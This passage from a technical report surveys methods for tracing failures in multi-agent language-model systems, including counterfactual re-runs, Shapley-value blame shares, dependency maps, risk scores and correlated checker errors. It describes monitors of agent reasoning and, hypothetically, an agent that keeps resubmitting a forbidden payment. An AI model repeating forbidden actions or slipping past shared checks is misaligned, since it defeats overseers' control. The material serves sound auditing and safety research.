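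*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether changing an action would have prevented a failure, and accounts for the chance that a rerun would have succeeded anyway. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. After a failure, another model read the record and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software then ran the system five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, which served as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

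As a placebo, the researchers picked a step at random and kept its original action, and 27.7% of these re-runs still succeeded. The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points above the placebo across 62 failures. No difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

One failure involved a customer who was owed compensation for late deliveries. Nine models rewrote the email that the agent sent at step 43, and these corrections succeeded in at least four of five re-runs, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models told the agent to look up an order at step 34, which succeeded in three of five re-runs, while the placebo at that step never succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five re-runs failed. The placebo at that step succeeded three times, which showed that the correction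 did harm and wasn't just ineffective.

The example also shows that the best place to repair a run can differ from where it first went wrong. Across all failures, models that agreed more with the others about the decisive step tended to be better at repairing it, but the rank correlation was only 0.43.

Ma and colleagues do not subtract the success rate of unedited re-runs from their results. If 27.7% of unedited re-runs succeeded in their systems too, about 19% of useless edits would count as validated, which is more than the share they validated on the Who&When tasks. Unedited re-runs may succeed much less often on those tasks, since they are hard. Canale and Soulis report that re-runs without guidance repaired only 6.9% of another collection of failures. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which introduced that collection, concludes that success after a complete restart does not by itself show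 that the original fault was corrected.

### Dividing the outcome between two steps

E and C both contributed to the wrong payment, but the effects found by testing them one at a time can't simply be added together. Having E read again while C's approval stays fixed lowers the chance of a wrong payment by 0.90. Having C check again while E's misreading stays fixed lowers it by 0.80. These reductions add up to 1.70, but a probability can't fall by more than 1.

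Shapley values, originally a way to divide the gains from cooperation, solve this by averaging. Let v(S) be the probability of a wrong payment when we keep the steps in S as they were in the failed run and resample the rest.

| Steps kept | What can still go wrong | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | E misreads (10%) and C misses it (20%) | 0.02 |
| E's misreading | C misses it (20%) | 0.20 |
| C's approval | E misreads (10%) | 0.10 |
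| Both | Nothing is left to chance | 1 |

Now suppose we restore the failed run one step at a time. If we start with E's misreading, it raises the chance of a wrong payment from 0.02 to 0.20, or by 0.18. If C's approval is already in place, the misreading raises the chance from 0.10 to 1, or by 0.90. E's share is the average:

E: (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

C's approval adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second:

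C: (0.08 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.44.

The shares sum to 0.98, the difference between the failed run's value of 1 and the system's normal failure risk of 0.02. P's share is zero because it pays whatever C passes. E's share is larger than C's because E's mistake was more unusual. The point-of-commitment rule still picks C because it looks for the last point at which the failure could have been prevented, rather than assigning shares.

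Shah tested this method on an artificial three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time, and each should receive half the total, or 0.455. CAR's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third, and they summed to 0.909.

The result also depends on whether keeping a step means keeping the agent's decision or its exact output. The table assumes that C approves whatever figure E gives it, but the trace records C's output as "Approved: 12,000". If the software replays those exact words, P pays 12,000 even when E's new reading is 1,200, so v for C's approval alone becomes 1 instead of 0.10. E's share then falls to (0.18 + 0) / 2 = 0.09, and C's rises to (0.98 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.89. Shah describes keeping steps at their recorded actions, which suggests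 the second calculation. Neither calculation is wrong, but a report that gives only the shares leaves out an assumption that can change which agent has the larger one.

### When either error would have been enough

Suppose the company removes C and adds an agent B, which reads the supplier's account number after E has read the amount. E and B each independently misread 10% of invoices. The payment goes wrong if either makes a mistake, and in one run both do.

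Correcting only E or only B would not have helped, because the other agent's mistake would still have spoiled the payment. An investigator who changes one step and holds the other fixed would therefore conclude that neither agent caused the failure. The point-of-commitment rule picks E only because E acted first. If B had read its number before E, the rule would pick B.

Shapley values do better. With nothing kept, the chance of a wrong payment is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With either mistake kept, or both, it is 1. Each agent's share is therefore

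(0.81 + 0) / 2 = 0.405.

This is a fair division of a failure that two equal mistakes each guaranteed, but it looks much like the division of a failure that required both. If the payment had gone wrong only when E and B both erred, each would have received (0.09 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.495. Most readers would draw the same conclusion from shares of 0.495 each as from shares of 0.405 each, yet correcting either agent would have saved the payment in the 0.495 case, while both needed correcting in the 0.405 case.

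### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists call this problem actual causation. It concerns which actions caused a particular outcome, not what tends to cause such outcomes. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) compare definitions of actual causation for groups of agents that act in turn with incomplete information.

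A but-for cause is a smallest set of actions without which the outcome would not have occurred. In the original invoice run, E's misreading is a but-for cause by itself, and so is C's approval. In the run with B, the only but-for cause is the two misreadings together.

Chockler and Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a degree of responsibility that builds on such causes. Suppose k actions would have to differ for the outcome to change, and m of them are an agent's own actions within the cause. The agent's degree is

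m / k,

or the highest such value if there are several causes. E and C each have a degree of 1 in the original run, and E and B each have a degree of 1/2 in the other. Degrees do not have to sum to 1. They do reveal the difference that the Shapley values obscured, because a degree of 1/2 tells the company that correcting one agent would not have been enough.

Causes are harder to define when agents react to each other. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' examples, an assassin poisons a victim's water, but would have poisoned it later if it had still been clean. Preventing only the first poisoning would not save the victim. The but-for cause therefore consists of the first poisoning and the assassin's later decision not to poison the water again, although it is odd to count that decision as part of the cause of death.

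A definition by Halpern and Pearl avoids this by letting us hold some actions fixed as they actually happened. If we hold fixed that no second poisoning took place, the first one is a cause by itself. But the same method gives the wrong answer in another example, where a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed, the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked. However, the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

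Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent's action can be part of a cause only if the agent had the same information when it acted in the real run and in the imagined one. They treat any other action that would have to differ as a background condition. The cause and its conditions together must also be as small as possible.

The researchers compared the definitions on 250 simulated card games that a team of two agents failed to win. In at least half of the games with 12 actions by the team, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included at least two actions in causes, by the researchers' criterion, and the but-for definition wrongly included at least three. Correcting these errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility in any one game by at most 50% to 112% in total, depending on how the degrees were calculated. The players followed simple, known rules and the researchers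 knew all the random events, neither of which is true for language models.

Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, the assassin who would have tried again has a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, while one who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. Likewise, an agent that keeps resubmitting a forbidden payment could be rated less responsible than one that gives up. Triantafyllou and colleagues' own formulas remove this advantage by leaving an agent's further attempts out of k.

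### Effects through other agents and through the world

An investigator may know that a different action would have changed the outcome without knowing why. The action may have influenced what other agents did, or it may have changed the situation directly. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects.

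In their example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis. The assistant recommends a treatment in each round, and the clinician can override it. In one run, the treatment failed. It would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

Let Y(a, b) be the chance of success when the patient's body responds to action a, but the clinician and the assistant later act as they would have acted after action b. We know that Y(old, old) = 0 and Y(new, new) = 0.82. The researchers also calculate the mixed case, Y(old, new), in which the later decisions change but the patient's condition does not benefit directly from the new treatment. It is about 0.374. The total effect then splits into two parts:

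Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)] + [Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)]

0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446.

Of the total, 45.6% passes through later decisions and 54.4% through the patient's condition. The paper writes the second part as the subtraction of a "reverse state-specific effect", but the arithmetic is the same.

The two parts would not always sum to the total if we measured the second as Y(new, old) − Y(old, old), which changes the patient's condition but keeps the later decisions as they were. This way of measuring it may seem more natural, but a treatment might help only if the doctors follow it up, and neither measurement would capture that combination.

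In the invoice run, E's misreading affects the payment only through C and P, so the whole effect passes through agents. If E also wrote its figure directly into the company's accounts, that error would pass through the state of the world, and the accounts would be wrong whatever C and P did.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part among individual agents. An orchestrator can receive no share under this method. In a second experiment, a language model acting as planner told two actors which objects to collect in a grid and where to take them. When the researchers made one actor pick up the wrong object, the planner responded with a new instruction. The method still assigned all of the agents' part to the actor and none to the planner, because the planner could not move anything itself. In the invoice system, O's instructions could likewise receive no share,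 even if they determined everything the workers did.

This analysis concerns what would have happened in the same run with the same random noise, whereas CAR's re-runs draw new noise. Nobody can observe the same run twice, and causal models that fit the data equally well can imply different outcomes for it. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore have to assume what they call noise monotonicity, which roughly means that noise favouring a higher value after one action must also favour a higher value after another. We have no easy way to check whether language models satisfy this assumption.

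### Causal share and blame

A causal share based on redraws measures how far a step departed from the agent's usual behaviour, not how much the agent is at fault, so it is lower for agents that are usually bad. Suppose that E misread 90% of invoices instead of 10%, while C still missed 20% of the errors. The same formula would lower E's share from 0.54 to 0.06 and give C a share of 0.76. E's share falls even though it has become a far worse extractor, because redrawing its step would seldom have helped. Substituting a correct reading would not have this flaw, since it would prevent the wrong payment however often E fails.

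Blame also depends on what a party could have foreseen. Chockler and Halpern make this distinction, and Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2024 paper applies it to the sepsis case. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how a newly updated assistant will respond. If we leave out the part of the effect that passed through the assistant's responses, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for that action instead of all of it. The percentage is calculated from the model, but the judgment that the clinician could not have predicted the assistant's responses has to come from outside it.

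A method that redraws only the agents' steps leaves some parties out of the calculation. P's design, for example, is the same in every re-run, so P's designer always gets a share of zero. An investigator could include the design by re-running the system with a different payer, but would first have to treat the design as something that could have been different.

### Practical limits

A re-run is informative only if the software restores the original situation accurately, and hosted language models make this difficult. Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, their outputs can vary with the other requests the provider is processing at the same time. Shah found that a model on a local machine reproduced its outputs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

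Parts of the system other than the language model can also make a rerun diverge from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, replaced the language model with a fixed program and saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Runs restored from these states diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed all divergence. Comparing copies of a saved state would not have revealed this fault, because five copies of the same state always agreed with one another.

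The final results did not differ in any of these cases, and nobody has measured how much such faults matter when a language model makes the decisions. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that none of CAR, DoVer and CausalFlow reports how often restored runs match the original. They recommend measuring this with unedited re-runs before interpreting the edited ones.

More re-runs do not necessarily make the results more accurate. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method that keeps the conversation before one agent's decision unchanged and samples alternative messages from that agent. C3 rebuilds the earlier situation by feeding the text back to the model. According to *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), such methods do not check their results against a model resumed from its original internal state. Averaging many samples reduces random variation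 but cannot in general remove a systematic shift, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes. If rebuilding the situation this way makes every run slightly more likely to succeed, averaging a thousand re-runs will not remove that bias.

Tools that act on the world pose a different problem, because running the system 200 times to find out why P paid too much could mean paying the supplier 200 times. CAR's demonstrations use imitation tools with reproducible results, and Canale and Soulis could undo a refund because their whole shop was a data structure. An imitation of a real bank or website would have to respond realistically to actions that no agent took in the original run. A rerun may also restore only part of the situation. If E's misreading has already reached the accounts, correcting only the message to C leaves a correct conversation alongside wrong accounts, a combination that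 might never have occurred.

The computation needed rises quickly with the length of the run. Testing three changes at each of 50 steps, with 20 re-runs for each change, takes 3,000 re-runs. Exact Shapley values for 20 steps require computing v for more than a million combinations, so CAR estimates them from random orders of the steps. DoVer also needed substantial engineering to save and restore states, and had to collect new failures because the published Who&When logs contain too little information to restart a run.

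*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) tries to reduce the number of re-runs by predicting which steps are worth testing. Its program uses features such as a step's place in the network of messages and how uncertain the agent was. With five picks per trace, it found 93% of the steps with large effects in kinds of traces that it had not seen in training, compared with 73% for a simpler formula. However, it learned from deterministic re-runs that removed single events, mostly in traces that the researchers had adapted from question-answering and programming tests. Correcting a step can have a large effect even when removing it has little, so the predictions cover only the effects of removal.

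Judging the outcomes introduces further errors. Suppose an automated judge misses 5% of wrong payments. Redrawing P's step would then appear to prevent 5% of them, and with 200 re-runs the point-of-commitment rule would probably pick P. Shah therefore prefers fixed rules, such as a comparison with the purchase order, to a language model's opinion. Human auditors confirmed 20 of the 22 repairs that a model had approved for CausalFlow on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp, excluding unclear cases.

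The strongest evidence that these methods find true causes comes from artificial systems. Shah could check CAR's answers because two small causal models had known causes built in, and Triantafyllou and colleagues worked with simulated patients, grids and card games. DoVer and CausalFlow dealt with mistakes that language models made on their own in benchmark tasks, where researchers can see that a repair worked but don't independently know the cause. A convincing test would plant a fault in a realistic team of agents, restore the team's state and measure how accurately it was restored, then compare the method's answer with the planted fault.

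## Mapping which agents depend on which

Traces and re-runs help explain a known failure. Suppose the company instead learns that E has been misreading blurred scans all month. A dependency map can help it find out what else could be wrong as a result.

A dependency map is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. An arrow from X to Y means Y relies on X, so arrows point the way an error would travel. Calls often go the other way. For instance, if O calls E and relies on the figure E returns, the arrow runs from E to O.

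### What an arrow can stand for

The nodes can be agents, documents, tools, memory, models or single steps of a run. "Relies on" also has several meanings.

| An arrow from X to Y means | Invoice example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| X may hand work to Y | O may send invoices to E or F | Whether O ever does |
| X sent Y a message | E's reading went to C | Whether C used it |
| Y relied on a claim from X | P paid 12,000 because C had approved it | How anyone established this |
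| Y reads memory that X writes | E and P share a notes file | Whether P read E's entry |
| Y uses the tool X | P uses the bank's payment tool | How often the tool fails |
| Y runs on the model X | E and C run on the same language model | Whether they fail on the same invoices |

Readers of a dependency map need to know what its arrows mean, because researchers define them differently. In *GraphTracer* (2025), the nodes are pieces of information, and an arrow means that an agent cited or relied on one piece when it produced another. In *ASCon* (2026), a language model draws an arrow from one step to a later one if the later step used the earlier step's output, worked under a goal or constraint set in that step, or judged or revised its result. ASCon's rules would link O's instruction to E's reading because the instruction set the task. GraphTracer's definition might leave that arrow out, since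 E took the amount from the scan.

### Maps from the design and maps from runs

A design map shows the dependencies that a system permits. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives such maps from source code. Its program recognises 143 constructs in five frameworks for building agents, such as the line of code that gives an agent a tool or lets it hand off work. The program then links each agent to its instructions, model, tools and memory, and works out where control and information can pass. If one agent writes to a memory store and another reads from it, the map has an arrow from the first agent to the store and another from the store to the second agent.

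In one example, a research agent that searches the web can hand off to an agent that sends email, and each email needs approval. The code doesn't show whether this handoff will happen, because a language model decides that during the run. The map therefore includes every transfer that the code allows. Across a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow's maps had a median of 17 nodes and 28 arrows, compared with 4 nodes and 2 arrows for the better of two older tools on each measure. Among 5,399 programs, AgentFlow flagged 238 (4.4%) in which text from a prompt could influence the use of a sensitive tool.

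A run map shows the dependencies that arose in one or more runs. *AgentTrace* (2026) builds one from logs. It draws arrows between consecutive actions by the same agent, from sending a message to receiving it, and from an action that produces data to an action that uses that data.

The two kinds of map can differ even for a system as small as the invoice example. For example, its agents might all be able to read and write a shared notes file, and E might also be able to run commands that leave temporary files on the disk.

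| Path | In the design map? | In the map of the run that paid 12,000? |
|---|---|---|
| O → E → C → P | Yes | Yes |
| O → F → C → P | Yes | No, because O never called F |
| E → notes file → P | Yes | Only if P opened the file |
| E → temporary file → P | No, because the code never mentions the file | Only if P opened it and the record covers file access |

The path through the notes file matters because it lets a figure reach P without C's check. A company that mapped only last month's runs might never notice it. The temporary file, by contrast, is a link nobody designed, and only a record of the run could reveal it.

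Run maps are also hard to draw because raw traces rarely record dependencies directly. Like CoLFA, *AgentTrails* (2026) links steps that share identifying strings. To create a benchmark for such methods, the researchers marked 234 dependencies by hand in 10 traces.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) proposes labelling each arrow with the evidence for it. An arrow is "observed" if the trace shows both steps using the same resource, "declared" if someone added logging to record the link, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. Even an observed arrow shows only shared access. If P opened the notes file and then paid 12,000, P may still have taken the figure from C's approval.

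The weakest assumption is that each step relied on every earlier step. The map of a run with n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, or 1,225 for 50 steps. Such a map shows only how long the run was, though it may look detailed.

Zhao tested whether dependency arrows with better evidence behind them help predict which runs will fail, using six collections of runs in which agents worked with databases, wrote software or browsed the web. In three of the collections, a simple statistical model predicted failure better from the size of the run and four summary measures of the arrows than from size alone. This gain depended on the type of model and the sample of tasks.

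Zhao then scrambled the maps, keeping the number of earlier steps that each step relied on but changing which steps they were. The scrambled maps predicted failure about as well as the real ones, scoring 0.0003 higher on average on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two of the four measures cannot change under this kind of scrambling, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The result is still a reason for caution, because a map can seem to explain failures when it mostly reflects how busy the runs were.

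### What is affected if E is wrong?

An agent's downstream set contains every node reachable from it by following arrows forward. To find E's downstream set, the company collects every node to which E has an arrow, then repeats this for each new node until it finds no more. In the basic invoice chain, E's downstream set is {C, P}. If E also writes to the company's accounts, the set includes the accounts and every agent that reads them.

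Following the arrows backward from P gives its upstream set, the agents that could have contributed to an error at P. In the map of the failed run, these are O, E and C. In the design map, F is upstream as well.

These sets are more useful when the nodes are steps instead of agents. An agent-level map can show that E's misreadings may have affected payments, but not which payments. If the company has maps of individual runs with a node for each step, it can start from every reading of a blurred scan and follow the arrows to the particular payments that may be affected.

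Using agents as nodes causes another problem when all results go back through an orchestrator, O. O sends instructions to every worker and relies on what each one returns, so arrows run both ways between O and each worker. The arrows from E lead to O, and from there to every other agent, including F. Every agent is then downstream of every other, so the map cannot be used to narrow the search.

The usual remedy is to give O a separate node for each time it acts. The run then becomes

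O₁ → E → O₂ → C → O₃ → P,

and E's downstream set no longer includes F or O's original decision to call E.

A map can also show where to stop an error. If every path from E to P passes through C, improving C can protect P from E's mistakes. Once errors can also reach P through the notes file, the company has to close that route or check the figures there too.

### A composite risk score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, turn a dependency map into a score for each agent. Their proposal is for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of their statistical models. An agent first gets a score for its inherent risk,

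R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

I is the harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each weight ranges from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers.

Each agent must also pass a test of its behaviour. When one fails, the system blocks all agents downstream of it. The composite score is

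Rᶜ = R + 15 × (number of failed upstream agents) + 5 × (number of blocked upstream agents).

For the invoice system, let P have I = 8, A = 5 and one tool for irreversible payments. Its inherent risk is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26. If E fails its test, the system blocks C and P, and P's composite score rises to

26 + 15 + 5 = 46.

Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the penalties of 15 and 5 themselves and did not estimate them from data. The ranking of agents can depend on this choice. In their example, an agent that sends alerts about breached limits scores 36.40 and one that monitors position limits scores 35.00. If the penalty for a blocked agent were 3 instead of 5, the alerting agent would score 34.40 and rank below the monitoring agent.

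The formula also counts a checker as another source of failure. Without C, P's score would be 26 + 15 = 41. Adding C raises it to 46, even though C reduces wrong payments from 10% to 2%. Narayanan and Nagaraj intend the composite score to measure how deeply an agent sits in a chain of failures, not how likely it is to go wrong, and the system does not use the score to decide which agents to block. But a manager who sees P's score rise after the company adds a checker could easily mistake this for a sign that P has become more likely to go wrong.

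The penalties also don't depend on an agent's importance. A program that formats reports has an inherent risk of only 4.80, but one failed and two blocked agents upstream raise its composite score to 29.80. It therefore ranks above the agent that reports the institution's capital, which passed its test and scores 29.00.

The blocking rule has a different weakness, in that it can block agents unnecessarily. In the design map, E and F are both upstream of C, so a failed test for E blocks C and P. The company then cannot pay any invoices, even though O could have sent everything to F. An ordinary arrow does not show whether an agent needs an input or can use an alternative. Engineers' fault trees make this distinction by joining causes with "and" or "or".

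The method requires a graph without loops because the system must settle the status of every upstream agent before it reaches the next one, and an agent in a loop would be upstream of itself. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore make a copy of each looping agent for every round and set a maximum number of rounds. Four agents with a limit of five rounds need up to 20 nodes. This is the same remedy as using separate nodes for O, except that here someone has to choose the limit in advance.

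The researchers tested the method only in a simulation with 17 invented agents and 15 dependency arrows. They forced one agent to fail, and the system blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. This confirms that the program follows its rule of blocking the agents downstream of a failure.

A separate monitor looks for changes in agents' written reasoning. In the simulation, this "reasoning" consisted of random vectors, with no language model involved, and the researchers added artificial changes to the failed agent and the six blocked ones. The monitor flagged only those seven agents. The simulation therefore provides no evidence that errors in real systems spread along the arrows.

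### Why arrows between agents miss common causes

Suppose the company adds a second checker. Each checker misses 20% of misreadings, and a wrong figure reaches P only if both miss it. If they fail independently, they jointly miss

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%,

and wrong payments fall from 2% to 0.4%. If they always fail on the same invoices, they jointly miss 20%, wrong payments stay at 2%, and the second checker achieves nothing.

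Two checkers that never exchange messages can still fail together if they share a weakness, for example because they run on the same language model. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A map of messages doesn't show it, because there is no arrow between the checkers, and a reader could conclude that they are independent. The map has to include the shared cause, such as the language model, as a node with arrows to both checkers. Following those arrows then shows that one weakness could affect both.

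Most real cases lie between the extremes. For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the joint rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for checkers that always fail together. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, they jointly miss 12%.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured such correlations for agents that forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. When agents ran on the same model, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. If N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

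N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so ten of these agents were worth only about 1.4. If the two checkers' misses were as closely correlated, they would jointly miss about 15% of misreadings instead of 4%. Checking invoices is a different task, so the company would have to measure its own figure.

The concern predates language-model agents. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising it. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes.

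Using another company's model for the second checker may reduce shared errors less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more closely correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more closely correlated between more accurate models, even those with different companies and architectures, so a company may find it hard to get checkers that are both accurate and independent.

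*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation comes from the measure, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If every model gave each event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated without any shared misconception. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how often two checkers would overlook the same mistake.

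*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers or model families can overstate a system's diversity, and recommends testing against actual joint failures. In the invoice system, the company would give both checkers the same misread invoices and count how many both miss. It can use a model node in the map to decide where to run this test, but not to predict the result.

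A shared model also matters less if other parts of the system largely determine the output. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that build investment portfolios, and warns that a shared base model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". However, each agent computes its portfolio with a different conventional program that does not depend on the model. The main risk is in the later stage, when the agents judge one another's work.

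Two checkers that use different models can still fail together if they read the same poor scan, follow the same mistaken instruction or run on the same failing server. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, call for maps that connect every layer of a system, from its hardware and power supply up to its agents, and list this as an open research problem. A company would also have trouble mapping the layers that its suppliers control.

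### Maps drawn by people

Some methods use a map mainly to organise human judgment. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, consider "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls how all the agents are set up. They suggest that analysts first compare a system with a few typical arrangements, since systems with an orchestrator tend to fail differently from groups of peers. Analysts then break a realistic task into parts, mark where one agent's failure could spread to the others or delay them, list the abilities each role needs, and look for functions that only one agent can perform. In the invoice system, no other agent can perform C's function, whereas F can replace E.

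In one scenario, five agents look for financial fraud by monitoring transactions, analysing patterns, scoring risks, checking compliance and issuing alerts. All five are versions of the same base model, and criminals discover wording that this model consistently misclassifies. Every agent passes the fraudulent transactions, and the system reports high confidence because the agents all agree.

Reid and colleagues would look for this weakness by asking whether the agents share a model, training data or similar instructions. They would then give all five agents the same legitimate transactions and new kinds of fraud. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar fraud but unanimously approve a new scheme, they probably share a blind spot. Agreement alone would not show this, since five good detectors would also agree.

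*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, presents a graphical language called Agentology. It has separate symbols for people, agents that behave predictably and agents whose behaviour involves chance. Different lines stand for passing on information or a task, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the environment. The last type of line lets a diagram connect agents that never exchange messages, such as trading agents that all react to the same electricity price. A second kind of diagram shows the order of events and how later events feed back into earlier ones.

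In one scenario, an agent at a public authority assesses an application for welfare benefits and labels the applicant "high risk", partly because of where the person lives. Other authorities receive the label without the data or reasoning behind it. Their agents use similar data and scoring methods, so they reach the same conclusion, and each authority takes the others' agreement as confirmation. The applicant then faces closer scrutiny from every authority involved and may never learn why.

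The scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, but its network of interacting agents is imaginary. It has two kinds of dependency, which a map should distinguish. The authorities receive the label from one another, and they also rely on similar data. If the map showed only the messages, each new assessment would look like independent evidence. Including the data shows why the authorities' agreement is weak evidence.

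Reid and colleagues' methods lead more directly to tests a company can run. Agentology better suits systems in which people, markets or public institutions are part of the feedback. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict the effect from the structure of the interactions alone, although the structure may suggest what kind to expect.

### Possible paths and likely ones

The usual reason for mapping dependencies is to reveal risks that no single agent's record would show. A map can show possible routes for errors, such as the one through the notes file or the effects of a shared model, but not how often errors take them. The path E → C → P looks the same whether C misses 1% or 50% of misreadings, but wrong payments would be 0.1% of invoices in the first case and 5% in the second. Transmission probabilities on the arrows would supply that information, if someone could measure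 them.

Counting how often runs use each path is a start, but the busiest path is not always the most dangerous. Suppose P takes the amount from the notes file for 5% of invoices and from C for the rest. The unchecked path carries all of E's errors, so the share of wrong payments is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%.

The notes file handles a twentieth of the invoices and accounts for about a fifth of the wrong payments (0.5 of the 2.4 percentage points).

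A path's importance also depends on how much damage an error causes at the end of it. Reid and colleagues describe a supply-chain case in which an agent misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and they propose planting that error in an isolated copy of the system. Analysts would add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart. They would use the map to decide where to plant the error and which agents to watch.

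A missing path can be more informative than an existing one. If nothing leads from agent E to the payroll system, E's misreadings cannot affect salaries. A design map supports this conclusion only if it includes every permitted link and every shared file, tool and model. A run map cannot support it, because an error may later spread along a route that no recorded run has used.

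## How an error spreads from agent to agent

A dependency map shows which agents E's misreading could reach, but not how far it will spread, because that depends on what each agent does with the figure it receives. C might rely on 12,000, reject it, or merely quote it.

### Adopting a claim and repeating it

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow a single false claim through a group of agents. They count an agent as adopting the claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action relies on the claim, so that removing or negating the claim would undermine the result. They don't count an agent that mentions the claim only to reject it.

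Suppose the supplier's previous invoice was for 1,200. C could respond to E's reading in several ways.

| C's output | Repeats 12,000? | Adopts it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved: 12,000" | Yes | Yes |
| "E read 12,000, but the invoice says 1,200" | Yes | No |
| "This bill is ten times last month's" | No | Yes |
| "Please read the invoice again" | No | No |

The third response is the hardest to detect, because a search for "12,000" would not find it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a similar case in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, although the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the third writes that costs rose because of supply problems. The fourth, which has no source documents, judges the report well reasoned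 and approves it.

Singh and Pawar tracked 346 wrong figures through such a chain. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of them in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's. A program that compared numbers with the source material flagged 91.9% in the first output and 67.1% in the last. In the final report, 23.7% of the errors escaped both methods. Some of these may have turned into conclusions, but others may have dropped out. In a second experiment without checks, about 39% of the wrong figures did not reach the final report.

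A cascade occurs when one adoption leads to another, as when C adopts E's figure and P then adopts C's. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes cascades to agents treating what others tell them as premises, taking repetition as support, and storing unchecked claims for later use.

### A model of spread

Xie and colleagues model adoption much as epidemiologists model infection. Agents exchange messages in rounds, and sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. An agent is upstream of i if i reads its messages, which the researchers establish from message logs. The model then works as follows:

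1. An upstream agent j holds the claim with probability sⱼ(t). If it does, it passes the claim on to i with probability β, the transmission rate. The chance that j does not pass it on is therefore 1 − βsⱼ(t).
2. If the upstream agents act independently, the chance that none of them passes it on is the product of these terms.
3. The chance that at least one does is therefore

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βsⱼ(t)).

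4. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ in each round. This recovery rate covers self-correction, forgetting and outside checks.

Together these give the update equation:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

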